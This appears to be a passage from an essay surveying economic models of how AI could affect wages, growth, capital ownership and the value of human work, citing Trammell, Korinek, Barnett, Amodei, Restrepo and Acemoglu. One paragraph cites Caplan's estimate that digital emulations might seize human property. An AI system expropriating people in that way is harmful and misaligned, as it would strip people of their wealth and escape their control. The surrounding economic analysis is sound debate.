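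Pay can fall across the whole economy in two main ways. One is that investment moves away from the tools people use. Someone with money to invest could buy a van for a human driver or a robot that runs a warehouse alone. If the robot earns 40% a year, the driver has to pay a similar return on the van and may not be able to afford one. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that progress in robots can lower wages in this way unless the technology that helps workers also improves fast enough. At the extreme, according to *Wages under superintelligence*, people would earn only what they could produce with their bare hands.

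### Pay below the cost of food

The other route to lower pay is crowding, in which a growing number of workers have to share a resource whose supply is fixed. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) bases its argument on crowding. It uses AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones.

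Barnett uses a production formula similar to Hanson's, with land as an extra input, and treats AGI as an enormous increase in the number of workers. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.35 for capital and 0.05 for land. If the number of workers grows a thousandfold while everything else stays the same, pay falls by 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, each worker has as much capital as before but less land, and pay falls by 29%. An improvement in technology of about 41% would offset that 29% fall.

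These exponents are invented, but the one for land is realistic, since Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at under 5%. At that share, a sudden crash in pay would have to come mostly from capital failing to keep up. Barnett thinks it might, because chip supply can double every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. He also concedes that AGI could help build the railways and speed up invention, and that pay might keep rising for many years.

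He expects invention to slow in the long run. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once useful ideas run out, adding workers to a fixed supply of land and energy lowers pay, as it did in farming societies before the Industrial Revolution. This argument is persuasive about the very distant future but does little to support a forecast for the next few decades.

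In those farming societies, pay could not stay below subsistence for long, because hunger reduced the number of workers until pay recovered. That limit does not apply to a workforce of machines. Barnett expects the floor on pay to be the machines' energy cost instead, which could be lower than the cost of feeding a person. Computers might also compete with farms for land and make food more expensive. Comparative advantage, the principle that even the less productive party gains by specialising and trading, means people would still have work, but it does not guarantee that the work would pay enough to buy food.

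Barnett puts the chance of wages crashing below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He guessed these figures rather than deriving them from the formula, allowing for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period when nobody trusts AGI to manage or govern. The estimates cover only wages, and he is broadly optimistic about how well people will live.

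### Living without wages

In his reply to Hanson, *What the Future Holds* (Bet On It), Caplan agrees that pay would fall to subsistence for people and robots alike, but points out that people also own land, capital and robots. His slogan is "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who expected growing populations to bring plenty, and Thomas Malthus, who expected them to bring poverty.

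The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied in *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* (ThinkProgress) that this means plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, as Karl Marx predicted. Caplan granted in a 2011 response for Econlib that someone with only their labour to sell would be poor. But he argued that in such a productive world, even a token holding of other assets would make a person rich by current standards, and a little charity could take care of everyone else. He thought a move to socialism would discourage investment and might end in civil war.

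In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put more faith in the welfare state. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Rich countries now spend 15% to 35% of national income on public social programs, up from single digits in the early twentieth century. The three calculate that if full automation raised American output and tax revenue tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They admit that people with almost no capital might lead dreary lives or even starve without such support, but they consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies.

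Many people own less than Caplan's argument requires. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel report in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. As of 2022, 42% held no shares. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City does not help build or run robots. The fastest gains may go to young private companies whose shares most people cannot buy.

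IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* recommends giving workers shares, stock options or part of the profits, so that they own some of the machinery that replaces them. This would help people who have jobs when the machines arrive, but it would do less for a school-leaver who has never worked or someone who has already spent their savings.

Owners could also lose their property. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), Caplan noted that emulations would live through millennia in a single human year. He calculated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of it happening within one human year would be about 40%. Hanson called a comfortable retirement for humans a reasonable hope but didn't guarantee it. Caplan's calculation doesn't apply to AI models that have no self-interest, but Barnett still thinks people might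 lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

People in poor countries have the weakest protection. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by importing machinery and know-how that made their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell expects this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can replace that labour, leaving each country's income roughly in proportion to the capital it already has. Barnett and his colleagues compare humanity's future to Qatar, where citizens live well on the work of migrants who are not eligible for most welfare benefits. But a clothing worker in Bangladesh who lost their job to a robot would not be covered by the welfare systems of the countries where most of the robots' owners live.

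## The view that copying makes growth speed up

In Hanson's model, the economy grows about ten times faster once machines can replace workers, but then stays at that rate. Writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who now run Mechanize with Barnett, argued that copying could make the growth rate itself keep rising. A developer with extra chips can run more AI workers and also train a better model, which improves all those workers at once.

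### Training paid for once

Suppose a firm has paid for a year's training for each of its 100 engineers, or 100 years in total. If it wants 200 engineers with two years' training each, it has to pay for 400 years. Doubling the total to 200 years would give it either 200 engineers with one year's training each or 100 with two years' each.

A developer with twice as many chips can use twice as much compute to train a model, then use the rest of the chips to run twice as many copies. Every copy benefits from the better training, though the developer pays for it only once.

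Human economies get a similar benefit from research. A country with twice as many people and machines can produce twice as much by existing methods, and its extra researchers will also find better methods that everyone can use. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that an economy of AI workers would gain from research in the same way, and also from copying.

### Why twice the chips could do four times the work

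Let *I* be the compute a developer spends on inference and *T* the compute it spends on training. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions.

The argument assumes that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so for any given model, output is proportional to inference compute, *I*. It also assumes that a developer can make up for less training with more inference. If the developer divides the training compute by some number *x*, it can get the same output by multiplying the inference compute by *x*ᶜ. A model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times as much inference to do the same work if *c* is 1, and a hundred times as much if *c* is 2.

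Now imagine cutting the training from *T* units to a single unit. This divides training by *T*, so the developer has to multiply inference by *T*ᶜ to keep output the same. The work that used *T* units of training and *I* units of inference now uses one unit of training and *I* × *T*ᶜ units of inference. Since output is proportional to inference for any given model,

output ∝ *I* × *T*ᶜ

Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2ᶜ, which is four when *c* is 1. Epoch AI illustrates this with four set-ups, measuring compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

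| Set-up | Training (10²⁶ FLOP) | Inference (10²⁶ FLOP) | Total (10²⁶ FLOP) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B: more copies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C: better model | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D: both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

D uses twice as much compute as A and produces four times as much output. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that output more than doubles when all the inputs double.

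### How well inference replaces training

The size of the effect depends on *c*, which is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the range over which several techniques work, based on research by Villalobos and Atkinson. Comparing the two ranges gives a rough value of *c* for each technique.

| Technique | Range in training | Range in inference | Rough *c* | Output when both double |
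|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model for longer | 16-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 | ×3 |
| Searching ahead through possible moves in a game | 40-fold | 40-fold | 1 | ×4 |
| Removing weights that contribute little | 10-fold | 10-fold | 1 | ×4 |
| Making many attempts, when checking is expensive | 10-fold | 28-fold | 1.45 | ×5.5 |
| Making many attempts, when checking is cheap | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 2 | ×8 |

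Other estimates are similar. Figures in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* imply a *c* between 1 and 2. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) gives 1.4, although the token counts behind that figure (1.6 million and 111,000) imply a value closer to 1.2. Any value above zero gives increasing returns, so the uncertainty is mostly about how strong they are.

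How developers divide their chips between training and inference offers a further clue about *c*. If *c* is 1, an even split uses the least compute for a given result. A developer using 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 for each, a total of 20 units instead of 101. When OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, its yearly inference used roughly as much compute as training a leading model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also uses an even split as a rough picture of the industry in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). But he explains it partly by the need to earn revenue from customers, so the even split is only weak evidence about *c*.

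These techniques can trade training for inference only over a few factors of ten, but Erdil and Besiroglu's argument doesn't depend on large trades. Suppose a developer can make the trade only while its spending on one is between a tenth and ten times its spending on the other. If it increases both in proportion, it stays within that range however large it grows.

Erdil and Besiroglu do accept a different limit, which is that every task needs some minimum amount of computing. For example, no model could write an original token with less than about one arithmetic operation, but after enough doublings of the number of chips, the formula would predict that one could. For any given task there must therefore be a point where more training no longer helps, and from then on twice the chips would do only twice the work. They expect increasing returns to last for "some number of doublings" but don't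 estimate how many. Three doublings at *c* = 1 would multiply output by 64, compared with 8 under ordinary returns, while twenty would transform the economy.

Revenue would also grow more slowly than output if prices fell. If AI agents wrote four times as much software and its price fell by 60%, revenue would rise by only 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu leave prices out of their basic calculation but acknowledge that falling prices would reduce the gains.

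### Chips that make more chips

Erdil and Besiroglu then imagine an economy in which AI workers make computer chips and nothing else. The chips never wear out, and each new one goes straight to work. A fixed share *q* of them is used for training and the rest run AI workers. If *K* is the number of chips and *T* is all the training compute spent so far, then

new chips per year ∝ (1 − *q*) × *K* × *T*ᶜ

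new training compute per year = *q* × *K*

If *T* stayed the same, this would be ordinary compound growth. Twice as many chips would make twice as many new ones, and the stock would double at regular intervals. But *T* keeps increasing, so the model gets better, each chip makes more new chips than before, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

In their example *c* is 1, half the chips are used for training, and *K* and *T* both start at 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 7.4 months, the third 5 months and the fourth 3.4 months. The number of chips would become infinite after exactly three years. Growth that becomes infinite at a fixed date is called hyperbolic. No real economy can do this, so some assumption has to fail before then.

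In the solution to the equations, each doubling of the number of chips, *K*, eventually raises the growth rate by about 41%, because the training total, *T*, grows more slowly than *K*. Epoch AI's informal explanation overstates this effect by saying that *T* doubles whenever *K* does, which would double the growth rate each time.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that several of the assumptions are unrealistic. Real chips wear out or become obsolete, and a chip factory needs buildings, electricity and very specialised machinery. The equation for *T* also counts all past training in full, but a developer that trains a new model from scratch loses some of the value of its earlier spending.

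Something similar may have happened before, though much more slowly. Trammell and Korinek mention a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which a larger population has more ideas, which raise output and so support a still larger population. Kremer used it to explain why population growth sped up across a million years. In rich countries today, higher incomes no longer lead to larger families, but a rich economy of AI workers could spend its income on more workers.

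### Waiting for the slowest step

A common objection is that thinking is only one part of most work. Suppose a workshop builds one machine at a time, spending ten weeks on design and then ten weeks on construction. If AI makes the design work four times as fast, each machine takes 12.5 weeks instead of 20, and the workshop finishes 60% more machines a year. If design took no time, output would double, but extra compute could not raise it further unless construction also became faster.

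Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build a model of the whole economy on this idea. They separate work that people can do remotely from work that requires physical presence, such as surgery or classroom teaching. If each kind of work needs the other, extra AI adds less and less to output, however quickly the supply of AI grows. Some designers could move into construction, which would raise the limit on output but not remove it. Kording and Marinescu note that computers and telecommunications became much cheaper but contributed only moderately to economic growth.

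They also find that output can keep growing if AI services can replace physical goods and services, not just make them more productive. Video calls have replaced some business travel, but software cannot replace a house. Erdil and Besiroglu's chip economy avoids the problem because AI workers do every part of chip-making, including the physical work. This assumes much more than that AI workers can copy themselves. A developer with an available chip can start another copy of a model in seconds, but someone still has to build the chip.

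Training may also run short of data. According to Trammell and Korinek, much of AI's recent progress came from finding ways to use the enormous amount of data on the internet. Further progress may require records of what people learn on the job, and these records might accumulate only as fast as the economy grows. Doubling training compute would then do much less than the formula predicts.

### When growth jumps, accelerates or barely changes

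The outcome depends on what AI can automate. Trammell and Korinek's 2026 survey in the *Annual Review of Economics* compares many models of the economy and distinguishes automating production from automating research.

| What AI automates | Conditions | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology stays the same | Jumps to a higher, steady rate |
| Production | Machines keep improving and resources are plentiful | Keeps accelerating |
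| Production | Machines keep improving but land and resources hold growth back a little | Jumps to a higher, steady rate |
| Research only | New ideas become harder to find quickly | Rises a little, after a temporary burst |
| Research only | Research keeps paying off well | Accelerates hyperbolically |
| Research only | Inventors lose their profits too quickly | May not rise at all |
| Both | Most cases | Accelerates hyperbolically |

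A formula in a technical note by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving shows why automating production can cause a single jump in the growth rate. When machines can make everything, including more machines, the growth rate is the share of output invested times the yearly output per dollar of machinery, minus the share of machinery that wears out each year. If the economy invests 40% of its output, a dollar of machinery produces 50 cents a year, and 10% of machinery wears out each year, the economy grows by 10% a year. If better designs raise the 50 cents to a dollar, growth rises to 30%, and if designs keep improving, growth keeps accelerating.

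Because nobody can make more land or natural resources, their scarcity can limit this acceleration to a single jump in the growth rate, though the jump could be large. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can't reproduce. Those inputs are now mostly workers, who receive about two-thirds of income, so technical progress of 1% a year produces growth of 1.5% a year. If machines replaced the workers and natural resources were the only such input left, with a 5% share, the same technical progress would produce growth of 20% a year.

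The effects of automating research alone are less certain, because production would still need people. Inventions tend to become harder to find as technology advances, so an economy needs more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate for the whole economy that implies only a small long-run gain. If the population grew by 1% a year, automated research would raise the rate of technical progress from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Progress could still be rapid for a period before that, as firms put large numbers of chips to work on research.

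Copying would help research because a developer can run more copies of its best model, whereas the average ability of human researchers tends to fall as a country hires more of them. Adjusting for that decline raises the estimated payoff from research, but not enough to make growth explosive. The payoff has been much higher for computer chips and software, perhaps high enough for AI research to accelerate by itself. Such acceleration assumes that research needs little besides computing and that developers can divide it efficiently among many copies.

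Research could also become less profitable. A company that invents a better battery earns money from it until someone else invents a better one. If AI made inventions arrive ever faster, companies would have less time to recover the cost of each one, and they might stop paying for research long before they ran out of ideas.

When AI automates both production and research, growth accelerates hyperbolically in most of the models. More output pays for more research, and the resulting technology increases output. Erdil and Besiroglu's chip economy is one example. The acceleration would eventually stop if some scarce resource were essential to production, but Trammell and Korinek expect it to last for a substantial period first.

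Growth was not rising when Trammell and Korinek revised their survey in September 2025, and the share of income going to capital had increased only modestly. They point out that an acceleration beginning inside AI research might give little warning in economic statistics. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) considers three paths up to 2030, and in the most modest one AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves gave only about a 50% chance that growth would become at least ten times faster if someone developed AGI this century, according to the 2023 version of Trammell and Korinek's survey.

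### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

The most popular version of this view comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It describes a future AI model that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. The chips used to train it could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies could work on separate tasks or collaborate on one. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses.

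Amodei says AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on the next model. He thinks one generation of AI might be able to build the next without help as early as 2027. His company sells access to AI workers, so he has a commercial interest in these predictions, but his growth forecast is much lower than the chip economy would suggest. He thinks the world economy may grow by 10% to 20% a year, and explicitly rejects 300%. The economy would double about every seven years at 10% growth, and in a little under four years at 20%.

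Amodei's reason is that intelligence would soon stop being the limiting factor. An air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Millions of brilliant biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow and clinical trials to finish. They would also face missing data, unpredictable systems, laws and physical limits. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by designing laboratory experiments that replace slow animal studies.

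He also expects companies to take time to adopt AI, because they have to check security, change permissions and retrain staff. Patel was sceptical of this in their interview. A new AI worker can read a company's entire message history in minutes, and an employer who is happy with one copy can hire more. Companies go to far more trouble to hire people, so Patel suspects that if they are slow to hire AI, it can't yet do the job. Amodei replied that large companies adopt even easy-to-install coding agents months later than start-ups do.

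Amodei also worries that growth could be uneven. Silicon Valley and places with close ties to it might grow by 50% a year, while the rest of the world grows little faster than it does now.

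## The view that people keep well-paid work

Some economists accept that AI models may one day outperform people at every job, but think people could still earn good wages. Some argue that compute may stay too scarce to use on every task, others that machines may make human work more valuable even where it isn't essential, and others that machines may remain unable to do some tasks.

### Work that isn't worth an agent's time

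Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) relies on comparative advantage. In an example that goes back to economics textbooks, a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because an hour he spent typing would be an hour not spent making deals, which is worth far more. The value of the best alternative he gives up is called the opportunity cost of his time.

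The venture capitalist is limited by having only one body. Developers can copy an AI model, but every copy needs chips, and the supply of chips at any moment is limited. In another example from Noah Smith's essay, a certain amount of compute could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor could provide an appointment worth $200. The AI is the better doctor, but using the compute for the appointment would cost at least $2,000, which is more than the appointment is worth, so the patient sees the human doctor.

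The same reasoning implies a limit on pay. Suppose a person does bookkeeping as accurately as an AI agent but at a fifth of the speed. Each hour the person works saves a fifth of an hour of the agent's time, so an employer would pay the person at most a fifth of what the agent could earn in an hour elsewhere.

| Value of an agent-hour in its best other use | Most the person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|
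| $1,000 | $200 |
| $100 | $20 |
| $2 | $0.40 |

Comparative advantage guarantees that the person has useful work in all three cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the work pays well, and the person can't live on 40 cents an hour.

Better models can raise or lower the limit. If agents become twice as fast only at bookkeeping, the person works at a tenth of an agent's speed, and the $200 limit drops to $100. If agents become twice as productive at everything, an agent-hour is worth $2,000 in other work, and the limit stays at $200.

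Restrepo explains that when one side of the trade between people and agents is much larger than the other, agents will do some bookkeeping even if people have a comparative advantage in it. If a growing economy needs ever more bookkeeping, a fixed number of people can't supply it all, so agents have to do the rest. Clients can then choose between a person and an agent, and competition sets the person's pay at the value of the agent time their work saves.

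An agent-hour might not stay worth $1,000. The opportunity cost of compute depends on the least valuable job that still gets it, and as chips multiply, their owners move on to less valuable jobs. Noah Smith argues that the case for well-paid human work holds however cheap compute becomes, because a richer society has more to spend on AI's best uses, which pushes the opportunity cost up without limit. This seems too strong. In Restrepo's model, when a shortage of compute limits automation, the value of a unit of compute falls steadily towards a floor. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a similar result by treating compute as a special kind of capital, though they add that the adjustment could take a long time. Compute earns very high returns at first, so investors put money into it until it earns no more than other capital does.

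Energy is a further difficulty because both people and chips need it. Noah Smith compares this to the decline of horses. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but after motor vehicles arrived, the city land used for their stables and the time people spent caring for them had more profitable uses. If AI became valuable enough, its owners could likewise bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith thinks governments would prevent this, and in a 2026 repost he favours laws to stop data centres using too much land and energy. Such laws may not be necessary if chips stay hard to make. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of chips.

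*On comparative advantage and AGI* extends the comparison with horses. It notes that people still keep some for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car, and argues that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one. *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that people could keep a comparative advantage in only a few leftover tasks, at a fraction of today's pay, while most of the gains go to the owners of capital. Noah Smith's essay concedes much of this. It presents good pay for nearly everyone as possible, perhaps likely, but warns that a few owners of AI could become vastly richer than everyone else. It also describes how AI might take over a job such as medicine, only for people to be needed in it again ten years later, when many medical schools would have closed.

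### Higher pay from a smaller share

Comparative advantage can keep people employed even if machines do nothing to make them more productive. Trammell considers a more hopeful case, in which machines can produce everything alone but people still add something when they work alongside them. One of his formulas for output is

*Y* = (√(*AK*) + √(*BL*))²

where *K* is equipment, including computers and robots, *L* is labour, and *A* and *B* measure how productive each is. If nobody works, output is *AK*, so the machines don't need people. If people do work, multiplying out the square gives *AK* + *BL* + 2√(*AK* × *BL*). The last term is the extra output from people and machines working together, and it grows as the machines multiply.

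A human designer who makes every hotel in a robot-run chain slightly more attractive is worth more to a chain of a thousand hotels than to a chain of ten, even if both chains could manage without one.

If *B* and *L* are both 1, pay per worker is √(*AK*) + 1.

| Effective equipment (*AK*) | Output | Pay | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% |
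| 1,000,000 | 1,002,001 | 1,001 | 0.1% |

Between the first row and the third, pay rises fifty-fold while workers' share drops from half to a hundredth.

The result depends on people and machines remaining at least slightly complementary, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. If they are perfect substitutes, the formula becomes *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, and pay stays at *B* however many machines there are. If the machines also crowd people out of land and other resources, one possible formula is *Y* = √(*AK* + *BL*). Pay then falls from about 0.35 to 0.005 as effective equipment (*AK*) rises from 1 to 10,000. Barnett's forecast of very low wages relies on this kind of crowding, which Trammell considers weak for now.

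People can stay well paid even if robots are perfect substitutes for them, provided robots are expensive to build. Adding robots is like adding workers, so pay doesn't have to fall if investors keep the amount of other equipment per worker, human or robot, unchanged. In Trammell's version of this case, pay depends on how much capital goes into a robot that can replace one person. If capital's exponent in the production formula is a third, pay is twice as high when robots take eight times as much capital.

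Average pay can rise even when many workers lose out. Trammell gives another formula with two kinds of worker, who can't move from one kind to the other. Machines raise the pay of the first kind and are perfect substitutes for the second, whose pay stops growing. If nearly everyone is of the second kind, most people get none of the gains in the hopeful formula, and some may lose. The differences are milder in the scenarios to 2030 by Korinek and colleagues, where AI slows wage growth in cognitive occupations and speeds it up in others.

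Even with some complementarity, pay could fall if investors preferred to fund robots rather than tools for people, as with the driver who couldn't afford a van. Trammell guesses that most people's income will eventually come from investments or redistribution, whatever happens to wages. He thinks full automation might make redistribution easier, because heavy taxes can discourage skilled people, but not robots, from working.

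### Whether the tasks run out

Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank them by how much compute a machine needs to do each one. As computing improves, machines take over increasingly complex tasks. Some tasks always remain for people if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, but if there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and can do all of them.

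Pay can fall well before that. In the model, production needs a reasonable balance of all the tasks, so whatever is scarce earns a lot. As in Hanson's model, pay rises while machines do only a few tasks. Once machines can do nearly everything, the whole workforce moves into the few tasks left, and human labour stops being scarce. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, pay rises until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then falls by about 85%.

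Investment counteracts automation's downward pressure on pay. New machines for the automated tasks increase the need for people to do the remaining ones, so pay depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios of how the two might progress.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Keeps rising, at about 2% a year |
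| Slower route to AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before the 20 years are up |
| Faster route to AGI | Run out in 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many go quickly, but some always remain | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

Faster automation can raise pay growth, up to a point. With the figures Korinek and Suh use, if the tasks reserved for people shrink by 1% a year, pay grows by 2% a year in the long run. If they shrink by 9% a year, investment can just keep up, and pay grows by 18%. At 15% a year, investment lags and pay growth drops to 6%. If the tasks shrink by more than 18% a year, pay collapses and then stays flat. These figures come from an invented economy, but they illustrate how two people who agree on how much AI will automate can disagree about pay if they expect it to happen at different speeds.

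Korinek and Suh point out that the brain's computing capacity is finite, which suggests that human tasks have a maximum complexity. Society might still reserve some jobs for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which the two economists call "nostalgic jobs". Reserving enough work could keep pay growing indefinitely, even after machines could do all of it. The lost output is small at first, but in their simulation it eventually grows to almost everything the economy could have produced.

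Scarce resources make the outlook for pay worse. When Korinek and Suh give minerals or other fixed inputs a weight of 10% in production, pay in the business-as-usual scenario peaks after about ten years, even though people still have tasks of their own. In a separate model where AI speeds up invention, pay can rise again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects, so it is unclear which would be stronger.

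Trammell objects to how they calculate pay after full automation. To model the move from today's economy to one where machines perfectly replace people, they had to choose which parts of the formula to hold fixed. Other choices fit today's economy equally well, and depending on the choice, pay can end up at almost any level. According to Trammell, Korinek agreed that there was no particular justification for the one they made. The size of the collapse is therefore much less certain than the simulations suggest.

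### What an economy would leave to people

Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, also asks which work would be worth giving to machines if they could do all of it. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, or without its price rising indefinitely. Likely examples are energy, food, science and national defence. He calls all other work supplementary, and this might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

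In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back growth. Machines may never take over some supplementary work. A hotel might keep employing human receptionists because the chips that could replace them are more useful in a fusion laboratory. But the receptionists' pay has to stay below the cost of the compute that would replace them, or the hotel would switch to machines. Jobs that are never automated can therefore be secure without their pay rising much.

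The claim that workers as a group are better off depends on a thought experiment in which a small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AGI and produces as people did before AGI. They would earn the old wages. In a competitive economy that uses its workers efficiently, moving them can't increase total output, so they must have been adding at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it. Total wages with AGI are therefore no lower than before.

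This argument is about the total, so some occupations can still lose. It also assumes that the people in the zone need no land or materials that are also in demand in the AGI economy. Restrepo accepts that scarce resources would weaken the argument, although he expects AGI to increase the supply of some of them.

Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute. In *Discussion*, their reply to him, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that workers today already benefit from partial automation, so wages under full automation could be higher than in a world without computers but lower than they are now. They also doubt that AI owners with overwhelming political power would keep paying people the full value of what they add.

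Restrepo's basic model fixes the long-run value of compute, so pay eventually stops growing. In his extension to scientific research, AI improves technology, which makes every worker and every chip more productive, and his formula for output implies that pay keeps rising as technology improves. If compute grows by 20% a year and discoveries become harder to make at a moderate rate (a value of 2 for the relevant parameter), technology and pay grow by 10% a year and output by 30%. Labour's share of output still falls towards zero because output grows faster than pay.

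The transition depends on whether compute or capable models are in short supply. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, workers move between tasks, and each occupation's pay changes smoothly. If chips are plentiful but no model can yet do the job, pay in an occupation can drop suddenly when a developer trains one that can. Restrepo doesn't discuss copying in detail, but it helps explain the second case, since a developer with spare chips can deploy copies of a newly trained model everywhere at once.

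Thompson and colleagues expect the change to be slow, because many tasks that AI could do would cost far more to automate than to leave to people. They cite an analysis of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### New work, and AI designed to create it

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) think AGI is distant and that, for now, people can influence what AI does to their jobs. They note that machines have been taking over tasks for more than two centuries, yet labour's share of American income rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century. They think this happened mainly because new kinds of skilled work kept appearing. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers were in occupational specialities that had not existed in 1940.

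They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they distinguish five kinds of technology.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at existing tasks | An electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Improves existing machines | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
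| Automates tasks | A robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A device that reads blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Rises |

Only the last kind is clearly pro-worker by their definition. A tool that showed "any kid with a screwdriver" how to service an aircraft would make servicing cheaper but eliminate the premium trained mechanics earn. If the tool instead taught those mechanics to maintain spacecraft, they would have new expertise to sell in a field where they would undercut few existing workers.

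Acemoglu and colleagues also think AI will often be better suited to working with people than to replacing them. Software that acts alone has to be nearly flawless, but a tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it is unreliable, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. One of their examples is the equipment company Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers, which reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. They have no data on whether it raised anyone's pay.

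Acemoglu and colleagues argue that even if such tools are good for firms too, firms don't buy more of them partly because employers have reasons to automate even when it doesn't raise productivity. Workers who are hard to replace can demand a share of the profits, so replacing them may reduce output slightly but still leave shareholders with more. American tax law also encourages automation by taxing labor more heavily than investment in software. Developers have built their businesses around automation, and many treat AGI as the field's highest goal.

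The three economists suggest nine policy directions. Governments could equalise the tax treatment of workers and machines, and use their spending on health care and education to encourage tools that support nurses and teachers. Licensing rules could let a nurse with good software do more of a doctor's work. The economists also want the law to give workers more control over how their expertise is used as training data. They compare the current practice to training an apprentice designed to replace you. Once an AI system is trained, every employer in the trade can use it.

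In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Gans finds the definition nearly paradoxical, because giving more people a capability makes it less scarce, and expertise owes much of its price to scarcity. Literate people lost a valuable advantage when everyone learned to read, but few people call universal education bad for workers. Gans also objects that the policies don't follow from a clearly identified market failure. That criticism seems fair for general proposals such as building AI expertise in government, but less so for the tax reform, which addresses a specific distortion.

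One of the paper's own examples supports Gans's first point. A delivery platform in China gave couriers with hearing impairments a tool that converts speech to text and back, so they could phone customers. Their customer reviews had been worse than other couriers'. The tool closed that gap, and they went on to outperform the others. Acemoglu and colleagues count the tool as pro-worker AI, and it was a good idea, but it created no new kind of task. It let more people compete to make the same deliveries.

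New tasks also have to stay beyond machines' abilities long enough to be worth learning. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine basic abilities that people already had. Writing instructions for AI models, for example, became a job only recently, but it consists of deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the result and trying again. A model that had mastered all the basic abilities could do a new job immediately, and employers could run as many copies as they had chips for while the first human trainees were still learning.

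## The view that copying a model does not copy a worker

When a company replaces an experienced engineer with a copy of a capable model, it gets a great deal of general skill, but not what the engineer knew about the company's own code, its difficult customers, or the sensible-looking repair that took the whole system down two years ago. In Becker's terms, this knowledge is specific skill, and it isn't in the model's weights. On this view, even a thousand copies would all start without it, like gifted new hires on their first day.

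### What an experienced employee knows

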